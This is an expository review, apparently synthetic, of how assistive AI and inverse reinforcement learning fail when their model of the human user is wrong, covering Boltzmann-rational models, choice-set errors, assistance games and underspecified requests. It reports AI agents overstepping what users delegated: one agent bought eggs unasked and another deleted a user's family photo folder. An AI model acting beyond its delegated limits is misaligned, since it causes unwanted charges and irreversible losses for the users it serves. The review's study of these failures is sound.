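# How assistive AI fails when its model of the human user is wrong

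## What an assistant assumes about the person it helps

Assistive systems help a person do something. They include autopilots, hospital alarms, driving aids, chatbots and, more recently, AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on a user's behalf. They all rely on assumptions about that person, and when the assumptions are false, the help can do harm even when the system itself works. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart, charging about $31 to his card.

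The purchase itself is a more interesting failure than the high price of the eggs, because he had not asked for one. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify the case as a "boundary violation", meaning that an agent does more than the user understood they had delegated. They found boundary violations in 261 of the 695 incidents they took from two public databases of AI failures. Those databases include only reported incidents, so the share is a poor guide to how often boundary violations happen in ordinary use.

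A *human model* is the set of assumptions, written or unwritten, that a system or its designers make about the user's goals, knowledge, attention, behaviour and expectations. The model is *misspecified* when no values of its parameters can match the real user, so more data cannot fix it. For example, a driving aid that uses a single number for its driver's attentiveness cannot represent someone who is alert in town and half asleep on the motorway, however precisely it estimates that number.

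### Where the assumptions sit

Human models are easiest to find when they are written as formulas. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot works beside a person and has to infer which task they are walking towards. The formula gives a higher probability to steps that bring the person closer to their goal, and one parameter sets how much higher. Because this assumption is explicit, readers who think people walk differently can identify and dispute it.

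Whoever sets an alarm limit decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one emergency, and so makes an assumption about how the person on duty will react to the false ones. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley found that operators commonly neglect automation because of its false alarms. These often occur because the designers ignored how rare the dangerous condition is.

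An assistant designed without a model of its user still makes assumptions about that user. An alerting system that reads out every fault in full, for example, treats even a well-briefed listener as ignorant. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the effect of this in *Must AI Spell It Out?*. They asked 114 people to watch four simulated delivery drones, 24 changing numbers in all, with the help of a voice assistant. For some participants, the assistant announced each problem in full. For the others, it shortened an alert whenever an earlier briefing allowed the listener to fill in the rest ("battery low" instead of "drone 3, battery low") and used the time saved to announce further problems. People who heard the tailored alerts caught more problems, and caught them sooner. A model of the user can evidently be useful even when it is wrong about whom it will help most. The theory behind the tailoring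 had predicted the largest gain for listeners who already knew most, but the largest gain came when people knew least.

In a safety assessment, the model of the human is a set of statements about what a competent operator will do. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond promptly, but the crews in two fatal accidents did not, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019).

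The assumptions about users that an assistant learns in training are the hardest to see, because they aren't written in the code and so nobody reviews them. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual ways of teaching chatbots to follow instructions lead them to treat a user's intent as settled and coherent even when it is neither. Developers who train or test an assistant with a *simulated user*, usually a second language model playing the customer, also pass on whatever the simulation gets wrong about people.

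### Who is wrong about whom

Some failures that look like a bad model of the user are something else. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, offers a notation that keeps them apart. Let $M^H$ be the person's actual goals and abilities and $M^R$ the system's (R for robot). The system works from an estimate of the person, $\widetilde{M}^H_r$. The person has their own idea of the system, $M^R_h$. A system that plans around what people expect of it also needs an estimate of that idea, $\widetilde{M}^R_h$. Any of these can be off:

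- The system is wrong about the user: $\widetilde{M}^H_r \neq M^H$.
- The user is wrong about the system: $M^R_h \neq M^R$.
- The system is wrong about what the user believes of it: $\widetilde{M}^R_h \neq M^R_h$.

The egg purchase shows why people treat these as the same. Operator acted as if the journalist wanted to buy eggs, but he didn't. He presumably expected Operator to come back with a list. Operator's behaviour didn't account for that expectation, or it would have asked before paying.

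Users misjudge AI systems in both directions. Jo and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate a fluent assistant, expecting it to supply goals they never stated, and also that they underestimate it and fall back on generic commands. Such mistakes can turn good advice into a loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the effect of AI advice on a person's decisions into two terms:

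$$\text{gain from the advice} = v(A \mid H) - \text{penalty for misuse}$$

Here $v(A \mid H)$ is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from the AI's signal $A$ on top of what the human already knows, $H$. The penalty measures how far the real person's use of the signal falls short of the ideal. When the penalty exceeds $v(A \mid H)$, the person does worse with the advice than alone. Better advice can still leave the person worse off, because people may misuse a more valuable system more severely.

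Kambhampati's rescue robot example shows what can happen when an assistant is wrong about the user's beliefs. A commander outside a disaster site and a robot inside it start with the same map. The robot then finds debris blocking the shortest path. It can clear the debris and take the path the commander expects, or it can take another route and report the blockage. If it wrongly assumes the commander already knows about the debris, it will take the other route without reporting the blockage, and the commander will see it leave the expected path for no apparent reason. Knowing more about the commander's goals would not have prevented this misunderstanding.

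In *Automation*, an undated essay, the MIT engineer Sheridan calls the art of inferring people's mental models "still very primitive". There has been some progress since. For *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had people steer an avatar past a virtual agent on a grid, and found that their moves partly revealed what they believed about the agent. But moving around a grid is very different from working in an office, and researchers often don't ask whether a system can infer its user's beliefs. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) surveyed systems that try to correct a person's model of a task. They note that all of this work assumed the system's estimate of that model was accurate.

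### The assistance game

To see what a wrong human model does by itself, it helps to have a setting where the person and the machine want exactly the same thing, so that no conflict of interest can take the blame. An *assistance game* is such a setting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it its best-known form. A person and a machine act in a shared world and receive the same reward, $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state of the world $s$, on the actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ of person and machine, and on a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value and learns from what the person does. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total reward,

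$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items while a machine watches, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. Her $\theta$ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips, but the machine starts out treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips. A machine that assumes she is simply pleasing herself infers that $\theta$ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the machine infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

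A sensible person therefore teaches a little instead of acting as she would alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect this. If she makes two paperclips, that shows $\theta$ is above 0.5 if she is acting as she would alone, but above about 0.55 if she is teaching. The machine has to assume one or the other, and that assumption is its human model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as central to the problem that actions both earn reward and serve as a signal.

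Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the framework to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Their assistant trained alongside a model of a human player and then saved real players a significant number of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant could do badly with real people if it misreads how they communicate.

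The game itself assumes that the person knows $\theta$. Jo and colleagues object that people often work out what they want only as they go along. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that allow preferences to change from round to round, but only on a course fixed in advance. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well once preferences can respond to the interaction itself.

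### The Boltzmann-rational user

Most work on inferring goals fills the gap with a *Boltzmann-rational user*, a modelled person who picks better options more often without always picking the best. Let $V(a, g)$ be how well action $a$ serves goal $g$, and let $C$ be the *choice set*, the options the person could actually have chosen from. Then

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V(a,g))}{\sum_{a' \in C} \exp(\beta\, V(a',g))}.$$

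With $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random; with a very large $\beta$ they nearly always choose the best option. After seeing an action, the machine applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g)\, P(g).$$

After the person acts, the probability of each goal is proportional to how probable that goal was beforehand times how likely someone with that goal was to act that way.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this approach covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, spoken instructions and even the off switch. For the off switch, the choice set has two options, pressing it or leaving it, and a press counts as evidence that the robot's plan was worse than stopping. They also warn that a choice set is easy to get wrong when nobody observes it directly.

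Suppose, for example, that a person is equally likely to be heading for a bench to the north or one to the south, and that a step towards the goal has value 1 and a step away has value 0. With $\beta = 3$, one step north makes the north bench 95% probable, and a second makes it 99.8% probable. But if boxes block the way south, she would have walked north in either case, so her steps give no information about her goal and the correct probability is still 50%. A machine whose model leaves out the boxes would still calculate 99.8% after two steps, and the figure would rise with each further step north.

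The formula also treats mistakes as random slips around the best choice, but people repeat the same mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) compares the formula with a model that adapts to a person's habits as it observes them, and the adaptive model predicted real human behaviour far more accurately.

### What operators of older machines already showed

Engineers encountered these failures decades ago, though they did not describe them with formulas. Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four categories. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring properly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever remains. *Trust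 in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit.

Misuse and disuse are largely users' mistakes about the system, but Parasuraman and Riley note that both can result from abuse, which is a mistake about the user. The psychologist Bainbridge described the assumption behind abuse in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The designer regards the operator as unreliable, so automates everything possible and leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". One of these tasks is watching for rare faults, which even highly motivated people cannot do effectively for more than about half an hour.

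Aviation, process control, medicine and driving have the longest record of problems with automation, mainly because people in these fields have long worked with it and investigators study their accidents. The US National Academies cited more than a decade of research on cockpit automation, along with similar effects in medical systems, ground transport, process control and shipping. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, draws on that record to warn users of today's AI that they may become less vigilant, mishandle taking over from the machine, lose skills and accept its output uncritically.

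Wang and colleagues point out that the older research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while AI agents take open-ended tasks from ordinary people in plain language. Airline pilots, for example, practise in simulators where instructors introduce faults. In another incident Wang and colleagues describe, a person asked the agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Such users probably do not think of themselves as supervising the agent. Ordinary users also describe problems loosely, and one agent error listed in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) is accepting such a description when the agent could have run a diagnostic tool.

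The findings about attention and skill should transfer to people who use assistants, because people have not changed. The remedies seem less likely to transfer, because they rely on selection, training and written procedures, and nobody needs a licence to use an assistant. Giving agents less autonomy would not fully solve the problem either, since all 12 kinds of failure that Wang and colleagues identified occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent worked alone.

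| Assumption about the user's… | What the design takes for granted | What goes wrong when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The user has a settled goal and their actions reveal it | The system pursues the wrong goal, sometimes with growing confidence |
| Meaning of requests | The words of a request show how far to go | The agent fills the gaps with guesses or does more than the user asked |
| Reliability of instructions | The user reports facts correctly and asks for what is good for them | The system acts on a false report or carries out a harmful instruction |
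| Ability to check | The user can spot bad advice, and will look | Errors pass through with a person's approval |
| Attention | The user has time for every alarm | People ignore or silence alarms and miss the one that counts |
| Readiness | The user can take over at short notice | Control returns to someone who has lost track of events, or lost the skill |
| Expectations | The user knows what the system will do | The user fights an action they did not expect, or fails to stop it |

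## Inferring what people want from what they do

A system that infers a person's goals from their behaviour relies on a theory of how goals lead to behaviour, such as the Boltzmann formula. Researchers call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, and finds behaviour that earns a high score, while the inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function.

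Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system that only has to imitate an expert can use a reward function that misses the expert's real motives, as long as the function improves the imitation. But an assistant that acts for someone in new situations needs to know their real motives, because it has no example to copy.

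### An option the person did not have

The simplest way to get a person's motives wrong is to misjudge what they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells peanuts in a flashy, expensive package and in a plain, cheap one that holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy package and buys it.

Suppose the plain package was out of sight, and a system that doesn't know this wants to find out which package she prefers. It starts with both preferences equally likely. Whichever package she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and $\beta = 2$. If both packages are in the choice set, the Boltzmann formula gives

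$$P(\text{flashy} \mid \text{prefers flashy}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2+1} \approx 0.88, \qquad P(\text{flashy} \mid \text{prefers plain}) = \frac{1}{e^2+1} \approx 0.12.$$

After one purchase, the system is 88% sure that she prefers flashy packaging. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the system is 98.2% sure after two purchases and 99.75% sure after three. If the system used the right choice set, which contains only the flashy package, the formula would give her purchase a probability of 1 whatever she prefers, and the system would stay at 50% however often she shops.

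As with the boxes that blocked the way south, more data makes the system more confident in its mistake, and nothing in the data looks odd. A shopper who preferred flashy packages would buy 20 of them in a row about 8% of the time at $\beta = 2$, and a system that also estimated $\beta$ would conclude that she chooses very consistently. Freedman and colleagues note that a system can easily detect a wrong choice set when the person picks something it had thought impossible, and should then fall back on some safe default, but this shopper never makes such a choice.

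Mistakes about the choice set don't always have this effect. Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing small grids with patches of lava, and randomly chose both the options each person had and the options the system assumed they had. When the system assumed options the person didn't have, as it did with the shopper, it tended to end up underconfident rather than overconfident. The median loss in performance was zero for every kind of error, because most errors didn't change what the system did afterward.

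Losses were largest when the system both assumed the person had a better option that they lacked and overlooked options they had turned down. The person's choice may then be the best one available to them but the worst in the system's choice set, so the system infers the opposite of the truth. The resulting losses could be about ten times the worst case for the most similar errors. Freedman and colleagues also proved that overestimating and underestimating the options cancel out on average, but only if the person would have chosen the same thing from either set, so the result doesn't apply to a shopper who would have bought the plain package if she had seen it.

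One of their cases shows how easily such a mistake could arise. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, since people tend to hear "goal" as "end". One route avoided the lava altogether but ended elsewhere, so the person never considered it and took a long route through some lava. The system counted the safe route as one the person had rejected, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about what the person wanted.

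### People who do not look far ahead

The shopper chose sensibly from what she could see. Other people see all their options and still choose badly by their own standards. The usual theory of good planning is the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big],$$

in which the value of a situation $s$ is what the best action $a$ brings straight away, $r$, plus the discounted value of the situation $s'$ that it leads to. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, made simulated people irrational by changing one part of this equation at a time. A lower $\gamma$, for example, produces someone who neglects the future, and distorted probabilities $P$ produce an optimist or someone who overrates their own control.

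They then inferred each simulated person's reward function from their behaviour, once with the correct model of the bias and once with the standard Boltzmann model. One set of tests had 64 possible reward functions, so a system that ignored the behaviour would give the true one a probability of 1 in 64. Inference with the Boltzmann model could give it a lower probability than that.

In one simulation, a person moves around a small grid with two rewards. They plan at most four moves ahead and only one reward is that close, so they head for it. The system assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. Such a person would go that way only if the near reward were worth nearly as much as the far one, so the system concludes that it is. But the person's route carries no information about how much they value the far reward, because they never considered it when planning.

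The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many of the tests, a system that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. This helps in practice, because a designer may well know that users neglect the future without knowing by how much.

Chan and colleagues also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour, provided the system models it correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever she preferred, so the system learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour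 supplied about half of the information needed to identify her preferences.

All of these people were simulated, because scoring an inference requires knowing what the person truly wanted, and with real people researchers would have to infer that too. This problem affects the whole field. The simulations therefore show that ignoring short-sightedness can be worse than inferring nothing, but not how often this happens with real users.

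An assistive AI may not always need the right explanation for a person's behaviour. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, consider people who skip their physiotherapy exercises. One patient may skip them because she gives little weight to distant benefits, another because he finds them extremely unpleasant. An app could help the first by getting her to imagine the future vividly and the second by making the exercises less of a burden. Nofshin and colleagues treat two models of a patient as equivalent if they lead the app to give the same help at every stage. By that test, a crude model is harmful only if its mistakes change the help, for example by leading the app to offer badges to a patient who needed help imagining the future.

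### People who misjudge how the world responds

People can also have the right goal and plan far enough ahead, but be wrong about what their actions will do. Lunar Lander is a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected flights from ten people and found that they generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad. If a system had to infer the pad's location from these flights and assumed that the players understood gravity, it would presumably place the pad too close to where they crashed.

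In *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy (2022) treats such players as rational people with false beliefs. The method looks for game physics under which their play would have been closer to optimal. For Lunar Lander it found a slower game, meaning that people played as if they had more time than they did. The system then uses this slower game to infer where the player is trying to go, and fires the thrusters that will get the craft there in the real game. In a study with 12 participants, this assistance led to more successful landings and fewer crashes.

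It helped that everyone knew the players wanted to land between the flags. Without that knowledge, a late burst of thrust could mean either that the player believes the game is slow or that they understand it perfectly and want to come down hard.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The people discussed so far have known their own preferences, but people often learn what they like by trying things, so their early choices are experiments. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. Its model extends the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown average payoffs. In each round the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that one or another. The person then sees the payoff, but the robot doesn't, so it can learn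 about payoffs only from what the person asks for next.

If the person already knows which arm is best and only slips now and then, the robot can simply pull whichever arm the person has asked for most often, and the total expected loss from bad pulls stays finite however long the game lasts. A player who has to learn the payoffs can't be sure of doing as well, because their expected loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

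The same robot can fail someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose her usual desk layout is worth 0.5 to her every day, while a new layout is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. If she tries the new layout and the first day is bad, which has a 30% chance of happening, her average for it is 0, so she goes back to the usual layout and asks for it every day from then on. The robot assumes she prefers the layout she has requested most often (or most recently, if there is a tie), so it never sets up the new one again. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind, paired with someone who always picks the option with the best average so far, can get stuck on the worse option forever.

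A robot that allowed for the possibility that the user is still learning what she likes would sometimes set up the new layout without being asked, at longer and longer intervals. She would find out that it is usually better and start asking for it. Chan and colleagues proved that with this approach bad choices eventually become vanishingly rare, as long as the person most often asks for whatever has done best so far. The robot should therefore respond to the same sequence of requests by obeying if she knows what she likes and by sometimes experimenting if she doesn't.

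Like the short-sighted driver, a person who does badly alone may be easy to help. Suppose every result is either good or bad, and a person repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one. They will never settle on the best option. But a robot with a correct model of this habit can infer from each request whether the last result was good or bad, so it can do as well as the best possible player.

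### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

All four errors come from a wrong theory of how people act on their goals. It seems natural to let the system learn that theory from behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour is not enough. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. The person's behaviour, $\pi$, is the result of applying one to the other:

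$$p(R) = \pi.$$

A system that observes only a person's behaviour $\pi$ has to split it into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which describes how they choose. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A shopper who always buys the flashy package may like flashy packages and choose sensibly. She may instead like plain ones and reliably choose what she likes least, or have no preference and buy the same thing out of habit. All three explanations predict every purchase, so observing more purchases cannot show which is right. The ambiguity remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

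Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and usually prefer the simplest. This doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Define the reversed planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so a person with the opposite preferences and the opposite way of acting on them behaves identically, and the program for that person needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The habit explanation is probably simpler than the truth, because a realistic account of someone's biases would have to say how strong each one is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest.

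They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as acting reasonably, that no observation could supply. Existing systems already rely on some. The Boltzmann formula with a positive $\beta$ rules out the shopper who picks what she dislikes, and the Lunar Lander assistant was built on the assumption that players wanted to land.

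The theorem limits practical systems less than it might seem to. People constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes and often agree, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that people share the assumptions needed to do so. Asking the shopper what she likes doesn't escape the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. But asking relies on assuming that people usually mean what they say about peanuts, which is much safer than assuming that they saw everything on the shelf.

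### Which errors are harmless

Some assumptions are unavoidable, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which of them can be wrong without doing harm when the system has unlimited data. Under the paper's first standard, an inference is good enough if the inferred reward function has the same best behaviour as the true one. The Boltzmann model meets this standard for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes.

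A stricter standard requires the correct ranking of all possible ways of behaving, which an assistant might need if the best one became unavailable. The Boltzmann model can meet this standard with a wrong value of $\beta$, but not with any other error. A model in which people always choose the best option fails even the looser standard if it contains any error.

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless only in the long run, though. After one flashy purchase, a system with $\beta = 0.5$ assigns a 62% probability to the shopper preferring flashy packages, while a system with $\beta = 5$ assigns 99.3%. Both probabilities favor the same preference, but an assistant that orders her groceries the next day may well ask her which package she wants at 62% and not at 99.3%.

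The looser standard also explains why the four errors do so much harm. The Boltzmann model still works despite almost any mistakes, as long as the person's most likely action is the best one, but the four errors can break this condition. The shopper can't buy the package she would like best if she doesn't see it. A short-sighted person most often does what is best in the short term, the Lunar Lander player what would be best in a slower game, and the learner what has worked best so far.

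### How much harm a small error can do

No model of a person is exactly right, so a designer also needs to know whether a nearly right model gives nearly right goals. In 2022 Skalse and Abate showed that a system needs the correct discount rate $\gamma$ and a correct model of how the world responds to be sure of inferring the best behaviour. They supposed that small errors in these would do only small harm, but two years later they proved that this is not guaranteed.

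*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all behaviour identically. Two reward functions 0.5 apart are already largely unrelated. If the system assumes a discount rate even slightly different from the person's, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true if the system makes any error about how the world responds to actions.

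For example, this can happen if a reward function gives 990 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Someone with $\gamma = 0.99$ values the penalty at 990 on entering, so a visit gains them nothing and the two terms don't affect what they do. Someone with $\gamma = 0.98$ values it at 980 and gains 10 from every visit. If everything else in life is worth about 1, this person will spend the day walking in and out of the kitchen. A system that assumes 0.99 cannot determine from behaviour whether the two terms are part of the person's reward function, and if the true rate is 0.98, they outweigh everything else. The same problem can occur when the two rates are closer together if the reward and penalty are larger.

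An obvious objection is that nobody has preferences like that. Skalse and Abate accept that a designer may be able to avoid the problem by ruling out such reward functions in advance. But it is difficult to do this without also ruling out the true reward function.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by a similar route. They also begin with a worst case. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the system's model in every situation while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum. The proof makes the person deviate slightly from the model exactly where the system has data. In their example, the person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter, $\theta$, sets whether high or low numbers are worth more. The person overrates a tiny range of numbers next to 1, but only when $\theta$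 is close to 0. The system observes a choice of 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1, when it is really near 0. Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to be likely in practice.

They then prove that under two assumptions the squared error is at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

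Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, while $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behavior and $\tilde\pi$ is the behavior the model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are. The formula averages this error over the situations the person actually meets, and halving the average error halves the bound.

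One assumption is that the data would identify a single reward parameter if the system had the right model of the person. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption, because going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

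The second assumption is harder to satisfy than the chocolate example suggests. In the two-package choice with $\beta = 2$, let the parameter be the difference in value between the packages. If that difference is at most 1, $2/c$ is about 5 and the bound is useful. If it can be as large as 5, $2/c$ is about 11,000, because the curve flattens once a preference is strong enough to make the choice nearly certain, and $c$ shrinks towards zero. The shopper who sees only the flashy package violates both assumptions. She buys it whatever she prefers, so her curve is completely flat and no amount of data would identify her preference.

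Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error when only the discount rate is wrong. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

For two actions, rewards up to 1 and rates of 0.98 and 0.99, this comes to 200. For comparison, a model that gives both actions equal probability when the person always takes the same one has an error of only 0.7. The bound is linear, but it rules out almost nothing for people who care about the distant future.

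Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity opaque and note that real data rarely identify a single reward function. They reject the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because a reward function with very small values and its exact opposite are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour.

The experiments are more reassuring than either set of proofs. Hong and colleagues simulated people on three grids who neglected the future or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the error in the model. For the test with real people, they trained a program to imitate the pooled Lunar Lander flights of their ten players, then moved the system's model step by step from near-perfect play towards that imitation. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate, and a small error in the model never produced a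 wildly wrong estimate.

But the system in these experiments had to infer only one number, the value of a goal or the position of a pad, and no value of that number could produce the kitchen payments. Skalse and Abate's proofs allow a separate reward for every possible step from one situation to another, so many more strange answers are possible. The two results are therefore compatible, and designers face a trade-off. An assistant that chooses among a few plausible goals is fairly safe from small errors in its theory of behaviour, but it will be wrong whenever the user wants something that isn't on the list.

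## Acting on requests that leave things unsaid

People can tell a language assistant what they want, so it doesn't have to infer their goals only from actions such as walking towards a bench or buying peanuts. This removes much of the guesswork, but people still leave things unsaid. The journalist who asked Operator to find cheap eggs never told it not to buy them, presumably because it hadn't occurred to him that it might.

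### Why requests are incomplete

People sometimes leave part of a request unsaid because they haven't worked it out yet. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that people normally start speaking before they have fully worked out what they mean, because conversation leaves them little time. People also leave things out to save effort. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people received a complete task and passed it on to a chatbot in their own words. They included every detail only 34% of the time.

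Requests to agents leave out even more. "Fix this code" doesn't say which files the agent may change or how much it may spend. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) consider this unavoidable when people delegate a task in ordinary language. Someone who spelled out every step would save little by delegating.

The assistant has to fill the gaps with something. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate this from the rest of its work. Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $I$ something the user might mean and $R$ a response. Then

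$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

An assistant's success depends on how well it works out what the task is and how well it then does that task. An assistant that understands 60% of requests and correctly carries out 95% of those will satisfy about 57% of requests, or more if some wrong guesses happen to produce the right answer.

Liu and colleagues argue that when a conversation leaves the intention open, a model defaults to what the average user would want. Training encourages this by rewarding helpful answers and often penalising evasive ones. Suppose that 70% of people who ask for a cheap flight would accept a stopover. An assistant that must answer immediately does best to assume everyone would, and it will be wrong about the same 30% of people every time they ask. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models won't solve the problem. A larger model might estimate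 the 70% more accurately, but it would still offer everyone the stopover. But this argument only covers what the conversation doesn't reveal, and a better model might notice relevant details that it does reveal, such as the user mentioning that they are travelling with a baby.

### Settling on an interpretation too early

A wrong guess would do little harm if the assistant dropped it once the user said more. Laban and colleagues tested whether assistants do this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction is about a boy making snowballs, and its first piece asks only how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say three hours. The right answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each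 hour and he gains only 12.

Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces and had a second language model, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and ran each conversation ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the original instruction in one message. The change in wording from splitting the instructions wasn't the main cause of the drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original score. The scoring was also lenient on guessing, since a conversation on a task with a right answer counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct.

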